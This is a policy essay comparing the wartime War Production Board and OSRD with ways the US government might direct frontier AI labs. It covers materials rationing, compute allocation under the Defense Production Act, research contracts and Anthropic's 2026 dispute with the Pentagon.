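# The War Production Board and the Office of Scientific Research and Development as models for directing private AI labs

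## The two wartime agencies and why they are compared with AI policy

The War Production Board (WPB) and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) were US government agencies during the Second World War. The WPB, which existed from January 1942 to November 1945, directed the conversion of civilian industry to war production and rationed factory materials. OSRD, a civilian research agency led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies from 1941 to work on military and medical problems, including radar, penicillin, malaria and, for a time, the atomic bomb. Both agencies left most of the organisations they directed under their own owners and managers.

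In the 1940s, Washington used the War Production Board and the Office of Scientific Research and Development to direct private industry and science on a huge scale, mostly without taking either over. The two agencies now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because a few private companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Policy writers call these companies frontier AI labs. Some people want the US government to speed them up and others want it to restrain them, but both groups have to decide how much of the work should stay in private hands.

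### War production: from advice to authority

President Franklin Roosevelt took about twenty months to give anyone real authority over war production. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman 1996) traces the false starts. In May 1940 Roosevelt revived the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense, which had seven advisers, no chairman and no power to give orders. In January 1941 he created the Office of Production Management, still formally an advisory body, under William Knudsen of General Motors and the labour leader Sidney Hillman. In August 1941 he added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, with the Sears executive Donald Nelson as executive director. The board was part of Knudsen's office but outranked it in deciding who got scarce materials first.

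The car industry shows the harm this muddle did. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran a separate office for prices and civilian supply, ordered cuts in future car production because carmakers were using steel that arms makers needed. The industrialists who staffed the Office of Production Management thought the decision was theirs. Roosevelt had to arbitrate, and in August he moved civilian supply from Henderson to the Office of Production Management. Carmakers kept producing cars, in shrinking numbers, until 10 February 1942.

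Roosevelt's order of 16 January 1942 made Nelson chairman of the WPB and gave him general direction of war procurement and production, including the power to allocate materials and factories. The other members of the board could only advise him. The WPB could also requisition property and compel any producer in the country to accept war orders. Gropman thinks the WPB seldom had to use these powers in full because companies knew about them.

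The board's reach was still limited. Separate agencies dealt with prices, labour and petroleum. More important, the Army and Navy went on buying their own weapons. In March and April 1942 Nelson signed orders that let the armed services clear their own contracts and rank their own purchases by priority. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later complained that he could have taken over all military procurement and had chosen not to. Nelson replied that his staff came from the industries that sold arms, so the services would have accused them of buying from their old firms, and that training civilians for the work would have taken too long. Gropman has some sympathy with this, because a civilian takeover of weapons buying in the middle of a war would have started a fight that Nelson might well have lost.

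The quarrels between agencies went on until 27 May 1943, when Roosevelt placed an Office of War Mobilization above the WPB. Its director, James Byrnes, had left the Supreme Court to work on economic policy. He could settle disputes between agencies and issue binding directives. When the Navy tried to go around Byrnes to the president, Roosevelt forwarded its memoranda to Byrnes to answer. Nelson had never had such backing, and he lost his post in the summer of 1944.

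Gropman cautions against treating the tripling of US industrial output during the war as proof that this machinery worked. The country had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers, and Gropman believes that better organisation would have produced more arms sooner.

### Research: OSRD and the project it gave away

The research side moved faster. Bush put a proposal to Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, and on 27 June Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, made Bush its chairman, and funded it from his own discretionary budget. The committee had eight members and no other staff. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the committee decided at its first meeting to contract research out instead of doing the work itself. This was radical, because the federal government then paid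 for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture.

Within a year the committee had started more than 200 contracts. However, it covered research but not development, left out military medicine, and had weak links with other government researchers. OSRD, which Roosevelt created on 28 June 1941, absorbed it, added a medical committee and drew its funds from Congress. By the end OSRD had spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, with a staff that peaked at about 1,500. Universities did most of the work, which matters when OSRD is offered as a model for dealing with companies. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 per cent of the research money, and the ten largest companies 12.5 per cent.

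OSRD did not decide what the armed forces bought. Bush had promised that his committee would supplement the services' own research and not replace it. OSRD could take a device through prototypes, field tests and small production runs, but the military placed the large orders. By 1945 the services had bought over $3 billion of radar, several times what OSRD spent on all its research.

Penicillin shows how the two agencies complemented each other. OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant drug companies, including Merck and Pfizer, to work on production methods. It passed information between them, arranged antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate, and organised the clinical trials. The committee lacked expertise in large-scale manufacture. The WPB helped the firms get equipment and eventually recruited 20 companies to produce the drug. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under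 $1.

The atomic bomb project began under OSRD. In May 1942 OSRD was backing five methods of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. That December its Chicago group achieved the first controlled chain reaction, but at the rate their test reactor worked, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken 70,000 years. The main task ahead was to build production plants. On 1 May 1943 OSRD transferred its contracts to the Army Corps of Engineers, where Brigadier General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project.

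Like OSRD, the Manhattan Project used private companies, which Groves brought in to run the production sites. But the Manhattan Project had one technical goal and one customer, under a single military command, while OSRD ran dozens of programmes at once for several branches of the armed forces and for Allied governments. Civilian scientists in Washington chose the problems, and contractors around the country had wide freedom in how to solve them.

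### Four ways to steer a company

A state has roughly four ways of getting what it wants from a private company. The mildest is to buy it by offering a contract, which the company may refuse or bargain over, as several firms did with OSRD's first patent terms. OSRD worked almost entirely through such contracts.

The state can also ration what a company needs. Under the WPB's Controlled Materials Plan, a manufacturer without an allotment of steel, copper or aluminium could make very little, however good its factory was. For an AI lab, the obvious counterpart is compute, the chips and computing time it uses to train and run its models.

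A third way is for the government to order a company to make one thing or stop making another, as the WPB did with cars. The government still has part of that power under the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950.

Finally, the state can own a plant that a private firm runs, as it often did during the war, or nationalize the company itself. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the American left to aim at expropriating the AI companies and rejects any bailout for their owners.

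The four can overlap. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a president might use the DPA to compel contracts and control the supply of computing power. If a government project took up enough of that supply, no company could train a frontier model outside it. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the result could come close to nationalization in practice. She adds that lawyers and officials would contest this reading of the act, especially if neither Congress nor the courts had approved it.

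The term "contract state" describes a government that gets public work done by contracting with private firms and universities, which keep their own ownership and management. OSRD is a clear early example. The war economy as a whole fits the term less well, because its contracts operated alongside rationing and legally binding orders. US policy on AI in late 2026 leans towards voluntary cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

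### Who compares AI with the war effort

Most people who compare AI policy with the 1940s choose the atomic bomb as their example. Gibbons (2026) finds in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of other analogies for AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The best-known proposal of this kind came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted for, opened its list of recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The proposal took its name and single goal from the Manhattan Project, but its two specific actions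 relied on contracts and priority ratings, the everyday tools of OSRD and the WPB. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before lower-rated or unrated ones.

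Gross and Sampat think the name "Manhattan Project" is misleading, and that OSRD is the better guide when a crisis brings many urgent problems at once, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme of 2020, resembled the Manhattan Project in that it backed several vaccines at once and built factories before anyone knew which would work. It largely succeeded, but nothing similar existed for diagnostic tests, treatments, contact tracing or safety in schools. They argue that an agency like OSRD would have listed the open questions, contracted out the research and combined the evidence.

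Gross and Sampat qualify their argument. OSRD worked closely with a military customer that would use what it developed, whereas private firms and individuals have to take up the solutions to a pandemic or climate change. They were not writing about AI, but the same difficulty applies because AI labs sell to businesses and the public as well as to the state. Whether their main argument applies to AI depends on how one defines the problem. If the problem is how to reach AGI before China, there is one target, and the commission's choice of analogy is at least coherent. If it also includes electricity supply, model testing and defence against misuse, there are many targets and users, and the case for OSRD is stronger.

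The fullest attempt to put the WPB itself to work comes from Benson Pham, a 2026 politics graduate of San Diego State University, in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium, a federally chartered body that industry would lead. It would draw on the WPB, on the defence research agency DARPA and on SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen US chipmakers that the Pentagon half-funded from the late 1980s. The consortium would work alongside the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science, and would have three tasks:

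- to coordinate energy permits, grid connections and shared access to compute;
- to fund research that no single firm has enough reason to pay for, such as evaluation standards, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and benchmarks for alignment (whether models do what people intend);
- to keep procurement competitive, so that no one company monopolises the resources the government supports.

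Private-sector members would hold a majority on the board. Member firms would match federal money, which the government would release as the consortium met milestones. The consortium could not develop AGI products of its own, and it would lapse unless Congress reauthorised it every five years.

Pham answers three kinds of critic. Libertarians doubt that officials know enough to pick winners, and he replies that the consortium would clear obstacles and guarantee demand without choosing which firm succeeds. Conservatives expect waste, and Pham accepts the slow and costly rollout of the 2022 CHIPS Act as an example. In response, he proposes a better design with audits, milestones and an expiry date. He takes most seriously the objection that companies will capture the programme for their own benefit. He proposes independent audits and competitive contracts to limit this risk, but concedes that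 no design removes it.

The WPB is a weaker precedent for this design than Pham suggests. He credits it with a model of contracts and guaranteed procurement, but the Army and Navy did the buying. One government official held the WPB's authority, whereas the consortium would answer to a board that companies control, and Pham's outline gives that board no power to ration anything or compel anyone. Without those powers, the consortium looks more like the advisory bodies of 1940 and 1941, which Roosevelt had to replace, with SEMATECH's funding rules added.

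The wartime record doesn't help much against capture either. To save time, Nelson directed officials in March 1942 to negotiate contracts instead of putting them out to competition, and about a hundred large firms received the great bulk of them. Pham also points out that the WPB dissolved when its job was done, though a successor, the Civilian Production Administration, carried on some of its work. When Nelson tried to start returning factories to civilian production in 1944, the Army opposed him, as did some business leaders who still had war contracts and did not want competitors to reach the civilian market first. Pham hopes that utility states, defence districts and research universities would defend the consortium each time it came up for renewal, but they would also have every reason to keep it going after it had stopped being useful.

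## Rationing materials and ranking orders, from steel to computing power

The WPB's greatest power over private companies was its control of materials, which Pham's consortium would lack. Federal officials first decided who got materials by ranking orders. When that failed, they gave each buyer a fixed quantity.

### Priority ratings

Under the priority system, a steel mill had to fill its highest-rated orders first, whatever its other customers offered to pay. Ratings are easy to administer because officials only have to decide that tanks matter more than refrigerators, without knowing how much steel the country has or how much of it goes into a tank. This works while the top-rated orders total less than the supply, because buyers with lower ratings or none then absorb the whole shortage. But a rating doesn't limit quantity, and every procurement officer had good reason to ask for the highest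 one. Once top-rated orders exceed supply, a mill can no longer use the ratings to decide which of them to fill.

Gropman, citing Herman Somers's history of the mobilisation agencies, reports that the priority system broke down very early in the war and that officials often had to reform it. The president and the service chiefs made matters worse through 1942 and 1943 by setting production goals well above what industry could meet.

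Suppose the mills can supply 100 units of steel in a quarter. The Navy orders 30 landing craft and the Army orders 35 tanks. Each craft or tank needs one unit of steel for its hull and one for its engine, and different firms make the hulls and the engines. The orders require 130 units in total, and all have the top rating, so the mills fill them in the order they arrive. The hull makers ordered first and get their full 65 units. The firm making landing-craft engines comes next and gets 30. Only 5 units remain for tank engines, which leaves 30 tank hulls without engines.

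The quarter ends with 30 landing craft, 5 tanks and 30 tank hulls without engines. Steel is 23 per cent short of demand, but the services get 46 per cent fewer finished craft and tanks than they ordered.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The WPB first tried a voluntary scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, which dated from November 1941. Firms at every level of the supply chain applied directly to Washington for the materials they needed for government orders. On 2 November 1942 the board announced its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in the second quarter of 1943 and took full effect in the third. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and worked in five steps:

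1. Each subcontractor drew up a bill of materials, a schedule of how much of each metal went into one unit of its product, and sent it to the firm it supplied.
2. The prime contractor, which assembled the finished weapon, added its own needs to those of its subcontractors. It sent the total to the claimant agency, the part of government that wanted the goods. The Army and Navy departments were claimants, and so were the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply.
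3. Each claimant agency estimated what all its programmes would need and submitted the figures to the WPB.
4. The WPB's Requirements Committee compared these claims with the metal it expected to be available that quarter. It then gave each agency an allotment, which authorised the purchase of a fixed quantity.
5. The agency divided its allotment among its prime contractors. They kept what they needed to buy from the mills themselves and passed the rest down to their suppliers.

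In the invented example, the committee might allot the Army and the Navy 50 units each. Each prime contractor would then divide its steel evenly between hulls and engines, so no hull would be delayed for lack of an engine. If the committee thought landing craft were more urgent, it could give the Navy 60 units and the Army 40.

| Invented example, 100 units of steel | Landing craft finished | Tanks finished | Tank hulls without engines |
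|---|---|---|---|
| Orders placed | 30 | 35 | n/a |
| Ratings, first come first served | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Allotments of 50 and 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Allotments of 60 (Navy) and 40 (Army) | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Under the new principle, according to Gropman, ratings no longer affected deliveries of the three metals. Once the committee approved a programme and set its share, that programme had as strong a claim on the mills as any other. The services still favoured some programmes, such as landing craft in the months before the Normandy invasion. But for the first time in the war, they had to plan their future demands as part of a long-term strategy.

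The plan divided the "three metals" into dozens of categories, including 13 of carbon steel and 21 of aluminium, and its paperwork occupied many thousands of people. The WPB gave most of the metal to the armed services to divide among their own contractors, so it controlled the totals much more firmly than the choice of weapons. Even so, Gropman concludes that the plan worked well for controlling what factories built and when.

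### Stop orders, surplus factories and small firms

Before the WPB began allotting metal, it saved metal mainly by ordering companies to stop making civilian goods. Nelson used this power more than any other. The order that ended car production in February 1942 was the most important, because carmakers had been using 80 per cent of the country's rubber, 51 per cent of its malleable iron and 13 per cent of its copper. Further orders in February and May ended production of more than 400 civilian products made with iron and steel. Stopping car production also freed factories and skilled workers. The car companies went on to make more than half of all aircraft engines and 80 per cent of tanks and tank parts.

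The board's worst failures came from controlling materials without controlling demand for them. Nelson had left procurement to the Army and Navy, and the War Department used up scarce steel and construction workers on factories it did not need. Locomotive works switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. Truck plants switched to aircraft, and a shortage of trucks followed. Gropman also cites the economic historian Alan Milward, who found that the government had helped to build new factories that could never have obtained the raw materials to run as planned. The Navy insisted on aluminium for ships' furniture when aircraft makers needed it.

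Small firms suffered most. Many went bankrupt because they could not get an allocation of materials, and the stop orders hurt those that could not convert to war work. Nelson admitted that small businesses had not received their fair share of contracts. He said in his defence that the country had 184,000 manufacturing firms and he did not have the staff to go to each of them. The large companies that held most of the contracts decided which smaller firms to use as subcontractors. The risk of overlooking small firms is a serious weakness in any rationing scheme run in a hurry, because an overlooked firm loses its supplies as well as a government customer.

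### Whether direction raised productivity

The most flattering figures come from the aircraft industry. Gropman, using Nelson's numbers, reports that its workforce grew more than fourfold during the war while production rose almost fiftyfold. Output per worker appears to have risen about tenfold, but the government had paid for many new plants, and carmakers supplied more than half of the engines. Economists therefore prefer total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined.

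Two economists have used that measure and reached different conclusions. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ethan Ilzetzki (2024) used wartime archives to study individual aircraft production lines. Efficient plants may get more orders, so he used shifts in military strategy to isolate changes in demand that did not depend on a plant's performance. He found that larger orders raised productivity, mainly in plants already short of capacity. Those plants improved their methods, contracted out more work and reduced absenteeism.

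In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Alexander Field compared output with labour and capital across all manufacturing and found that productivity was lower in 1948 than in 1941. He blames the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, along with shortages, hoarding and stop-start production.

Both findings can be right. A plant that makes thousands of copies of one bomber gets better at it, while an economy that changes most of its products at once loses a lot of efficiency. Neither study isolates the effect of rationing. Ilzetzki's result is about large orders, which a government can place without rationing anything. Field's is closer to the WPB's work, since the Controlled Materials Plan was supposed to fix material shortages and hoarding. Gropman thinks the contracts also gave companies little reason to economise, since most paid a firm's costs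 plus a fee, usually 5 per cent. The wartime record is therefore good evidence that a government can redirect production quickly, but not that central direction makes industry as a whole more efficient.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress carried both wartime methods into the Defense Production Act of 1950. In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Research Service explains that Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for materials and services. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

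The regulations under the act set two ratings, DX and DO. Suppliers must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. Only the defense secretary can approve a DX rating. Title I also covers allocation, the legal successor to the wartime allotment. Congress let other parts of the 1950 act lapse, including the powers over wages and prices.

Officials are still writing rules for both methods. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) describes a December 2026 Interior Department rule on rated orders and allocation orders for energy. Companies must accept rated orders, with some exceptions, and a wilful violation is a crime.

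The act is in force in early December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December. The stopgap funding law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September, and the president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. For AI, this limit may be weaker than it looks, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

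In recent years presidents have relied heavily on a different part of the act, Title III, which lets them subsidise production. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for work under the act since the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists some of the latest spending, including $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. Republican candidates in close races appeared at several of the announcements. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that administrations of both parties have kept widening the definition of national defense to subsidise favoured industries.

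His complaint matters for AI because if a coal plant counts as national defense, a data centre surely could too. But dividing a scarce input among rival companies is very different from handing out subsidies, and the recent spending gives little reason to think federal agencies could do it well.

### Rationing AI chips

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal would have given items in the AI supply chain a DX rating, the same priority as the Pentagon's most urgent weapons programmes. Title I works through federal contracts, so a lab could not claim the rating for its own purchases unless the government first brought the lab into a defence programme, perhaps through the multiyear contracts the commission also proposed.

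The steel example also applies to AI chips. Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 units in a quarter, and two labs with government contracts place DX orders, Lab A for 70 units and Lab B for 60. Universities, hospitals and start-ups without a rating get nothing. Current rules rank orders with the same rating by the delivery date each buyer requires. If Lab A has asked for the earlier date, it gets all 70 units and Lab B gets the remaining 30, even though nobody in government has decided that Lab A's work is more important.

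With allotments, an agency could give each lab 40 units and keep 20 for universities and independent safety testers. It could also cut off a lab that broke its rules. But it would have to judge each lab's needs and defend its allotments against companies with a lot of money at stake.

So the DX proposal would work best on a small scale. If rated orders came to 40 units out of 100, the government's projects would get their chips on time and everyone else would share the remaining 60. A rating for the whole AI supply chain could recreate the problem of 1942, with too many buyers given top priority.

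### Where compute differs from steel

The WPB rationed metal from mills in the United States. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. Washington could use the DPA to tell an American chip company which customer to supply first, but not to make a Taiwanese factory produce more. Roosevelt faced a milder version of this problem and set up the Combined Raw Materials Board with Britain in January 1942 to coordinate the two countries' supplies. A chip-rationing scheme would probably need a similar agreement with Taiwan. Export controls, a separate power, can keep chips from foreign buyers but cannot increase the supply.

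Electricity fits the wartime model better, because power stations and transmission lines are domestic and officials can measure how much power they deliver. Roll Call reports that the government has already declared transformers and transmission lines essential to national defense, though it did so to subsidise them.

Steel is also used up once it goes into a tank, but a chip can run for years, so rationing new chips would at first do little to a lab that already had plenty. To reach existing chips, the government would have to ration computing time. Many labs rent much of theirs from cloud companies, which already meter each customer's use and could reassign capacity between customers far faster than a mill could redirect steel. Title I covers services as well as materials, so rented computing time is at least a plausible target. But Google owns its data centres and designs many of its own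 chips, so rationing only rented time would restrict its competitors while leaving Google largely unaffected.

The WPB's control over how companies used their rations varied by material. The Army wanted it to stop newspapers from printing comic strips, which the Army considered a waste of paper. Nelson refused. He would limit how much newsprint a publisher got, but thought that a government that dictated its use would end up censoring cartoons and editorials. Allotments of metal were stricter because they were tied to approved programmes, and an inspector could see whether a factory had turned its steel into landing craft.

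An AI lab is a harder case than either. It can use the same chips to train a more dangerous model or to test an existing one for faults, and an outsider looking at the data centre could not easily tell which. A priority order determines who gets chips first, but not how a lab trains its model, what tests it runs or when it releases the result. The government could make an allotment conditional on those things, but it would then need inspectors who understood the training, and it would be much closer to the kind of control Nelson rejected for newspapers.

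The biggest difference between rationing steel and rationing computing power is how quickly the amount needed changes. The Controlled Materials Plan depended on knowing how much steel went into a tank, and that figure changed slowly. AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. President Biden used the DPA in October 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would have fallen below that threshold.

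Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a government could do a lot to speed up one lab or hold back another by moving chips between them. Capping what models can do is much harder. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability in a year, a lab allotted 50 units could do what had taken 100 the year before. To hold capabilities steady, the agency would have to keep cutting allotments as fast as the labs discovered better algorithms. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so officials would have to get the real figures from the companies they were rationing.

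## The research contract, from OSRD to AI companies

An allotment of chips limits how much a lab can do, but it doesn't set the lab to work on a particular problem. The government can offer a research contract to do that, as OSRD did. OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in the year ending in mid-1941 to $142.5 million two years later. It had so little precedent that it had to invent most of its contract terms.

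### From proposal to final report

A weapons project usually began in one of OSRD's sections, small groups of civilian specialists who worked closely with military officers. The idea could come from the section, the armed services or an Allied government. According to Gross and Sampat, the section drew up a proposal with a plan of work, possible contractors, cost and duration. The National Defense Research Committee, by then a branch of OSRD, voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve an urgent request immediately.

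To find contractors, officials used a catalogue of university laboratories that they had compiled in the summer of 1940 and nicknamed "the Bible". They favoured institutions that needed the fewest new staff and the least new equipment. They were less concerned with cost or with distributing the money widely, and ten states received 90 per cent of it.

The review could take less than a week. OSRD then sent a letter of intent, and the contractor almost always started work weeks or months before signing a contract. MIT's radar laboratory began research on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT and the government settled the contract terms. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well.

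The contractor promised only to investigate a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date. OSRD described the objective in general terms and left the method to the contractor. Bush defended this looseness in a letter of December 1945, quoted in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens 1994). He wrote that neither side knows in advance what research will find or cost, so a research contract cannot contain specifications or go to competitive bidding. A contractor that applied its skill and reported the results had done what it was paid to do, even if the research failed.

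Short contracts gave OSRD some protection against paying for years of useless work. It also relied on military liaison officers, who followed individual projects, arranged field tests and prepared for mass production. The services kept reassigning these officers, a problem OSRD never fully solved.

Contractors also received money for overhead, the general costs of a project such as buildings and administration. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, give the rates as 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms. They consider this generous, and think OSRD paid it to make it worthwhile for contractors to lend out their top scientists.

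### Who owned the inventions

Several companies refused to sign the committee's contracts, despite the money, because its first patent clause let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it.

The firms had a reasonable complaint. The government wanted them to move their best researchers from their own projects to problems it had chosen, and to do the work at cost. Those problems were often close to a firm's normal business, so an invention might rest on years of work the firm had paid for itself. Under the first clause, the government could license that invention to a competitor and refuse a licence to the firm that made it.

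After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on a new clause, which became known as the long form. OSRD kept the original clause, known as the short form, for other kinds of work.

| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Who had first claim on a patent | The government | The contractor |
| What the other side got | Whatever the government decided | A permanent, royalty-free government licence for military and national defence uses |
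| Where OSRD used it | Large university laboratories, medicine and, later, atomic research | Most research by companies |

Under the long form, a contractor had to report every invention. If it chose not to seek a patent, the government could seek one and give the contractor a free licence. The government had wanted its own licence to cover all public uses but did not get that term.

The short form made sense where the government had supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, as at MIT. Atomic research started under the long form, and OSRD switched it to the short form once a bomb looked possible. Medical researchers generally disapproved of patents, so the short form caused little argument among universities, but it may have put off drug companies. Many of the firms in the malaria programme never signed a formal contract.

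### Penicillin and the self-funded firm

In its penicillin work, OSRD helped companies that were spending their own money. Its medical committee ran two programmes at once, one to make the drug synthetically and the other to grow natural penicillin in bulk. Several leading firms were already researching synthesis, so the committee gave them token contracts with no funding, mainly to help them share information and license each other's inventions. Firms in the natural penicillin programme also paid for their own work, out of patriotism, concern for their reputations or fear of falling behind competitors.

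The government gave penicillin makers help that no firm could easily get alone, including antitrust waivers, rivals' findings, scarce equipment and the work of an Agriculture Department laboratory on raising yields from the mould. The firms let OSRD organise clinical testing because the drug was so scarce. They supplied OSRD with penicillin, at first free and later at cost, and the drug went to hospitals that agreed to send back detailed case reports. The reports eventually covered more than 10,000 patients.

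The firms' monthly output of penicillin rose from about 40 million units in 1942, enough to treat 40 people, to nearly 650 billion by June 1945, enough for about 650,000. The synthetic programme never produced a usable supply during the war, and it may have done some harm, because firms had reason to hesitate over building fermentation plants that a synthetic drug would make worthless.

The wartime penicillin programme is the closest parallel to today's frontier AI labs, which, like the penicillin firms, pay for most of their own research. A government could help rival labs share safety findings without breaking antitrust law, and it could organise tests that need classified knowledge. But natural penicillin was a known molecule, so the firms had little to protect except their manufacturing processes, whereas an AI lab's models are its main commercial secret.

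The malaria programme is more useful on that point because firms there did have valuable compounds to protect. OSRD created categories of information that let them submit compounds in confidence, and more than 100 firms and institutions contributed to the final survey. The arrangement caused a lot of controversy because Bush wanted wider disclosure than the programme's leader would allow. An exchange of test results between AI labs would probably cause the same dispute.

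### The contract state and its critics

Owens argues that Bush was able to mobilise science quickly because managers in Washington were separate from private contractors, but that this split later defeated his hopes for civilian oversight. After the war, such arrangements multiplied, and no central body could control them. By the start of 1946, about a quarter of OSRD's remaining programme had gone to the armed services, mostly to the Navy. A few weeks earlier, Bush had warned that weapons research might become "an uncoordinated scramble between services".

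The political scientist Don K. Price called the new system "federalism by contract" in *Government and Science* (1954). Private institutions carried out national policy with federal money, much as the states do, but they did not answer to voters. H. L. Nieburg was harsher in *In the Name of Science* (1966), which helped popularise the term "contract state". He thought contractors were capturing public policy for private benefit. An agency that contracts out its technical work can lose the staff who can judge it, and then has to ask its contractors what to buy next.

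Gross and Sampat defend OSRD, though they are not answering Nieburg directly. They argue that in a crisis, spending too much on research usually does far less harm than spending too little, so a government should put speed ahead of economy. OSRD also had leading scientists of its own, which makes it a poor example of an agency that cannot judge its contractors. They caution, however, that much of the evidence for its success comes from people who ran it and had their own policies to promote.

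I find the defence convincing for the war years and much less so for what followed.

OSRD was a temporary emergency agency that closed in 1947. The government will probably buy AI for decades, so Owens's question about who supervises the contractors applies from the start.

### What the labs can refuse

Companies had reasons besides money to work with OSRD. It could help their employees get draft deferments, and most people at home had friends or relatives in uniform. OSRD also had alternatives to companies, since by October 1941 its research had already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists, many of them at universities. Even so, companies forced it to rewrite its patent clause.

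Only a few companies can supply a government with the most capable AI models, and the government is a minor source of their money. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO 2025). Pham reports in the Hamiltonian Journal that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029. The full $200 million would cover less than 0.2 per cent of that.

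The Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025, mostly avoids this bargaining. The Energy Department is building an AI platform for science from its seventeen national laboratories, federal supercomputers and government datasets. The executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but Pham complains that Genesis has no mechanism for using private firms' ability to build at scale and requires very little of the frontier labs.

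Competition among the labs does give the government one strong advantage. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that at least one rival, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want."

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The main test of this bargaining came in early 2026. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified military networks, partly through software from the defence contractor Palantir. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

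On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Amodei said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the DPA to force the removal of its safeguards. In a statement quoted by Live in the Future, he called the threats "inherently contradictory", because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.

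Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced the supply chain label, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon issued its formal decision on 3 March and then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. The label also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI disclosed its own agreement. The company accepted "any lawful use" but tied surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. After a public backlash, it added that the military would not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman thinks the important difference is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted to enforce its own prohibitions, whereas OpenAI's terms let the government decide what the law allows. Altman said that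 Anthropic may have wanted "more operational control than we did", according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026).

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can pose a supply chain risk without any bad motive if it might alter a product so that it stops performing a function the Pentagon needs. The Pentagon had pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding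 and said it had no remote "kill switch".

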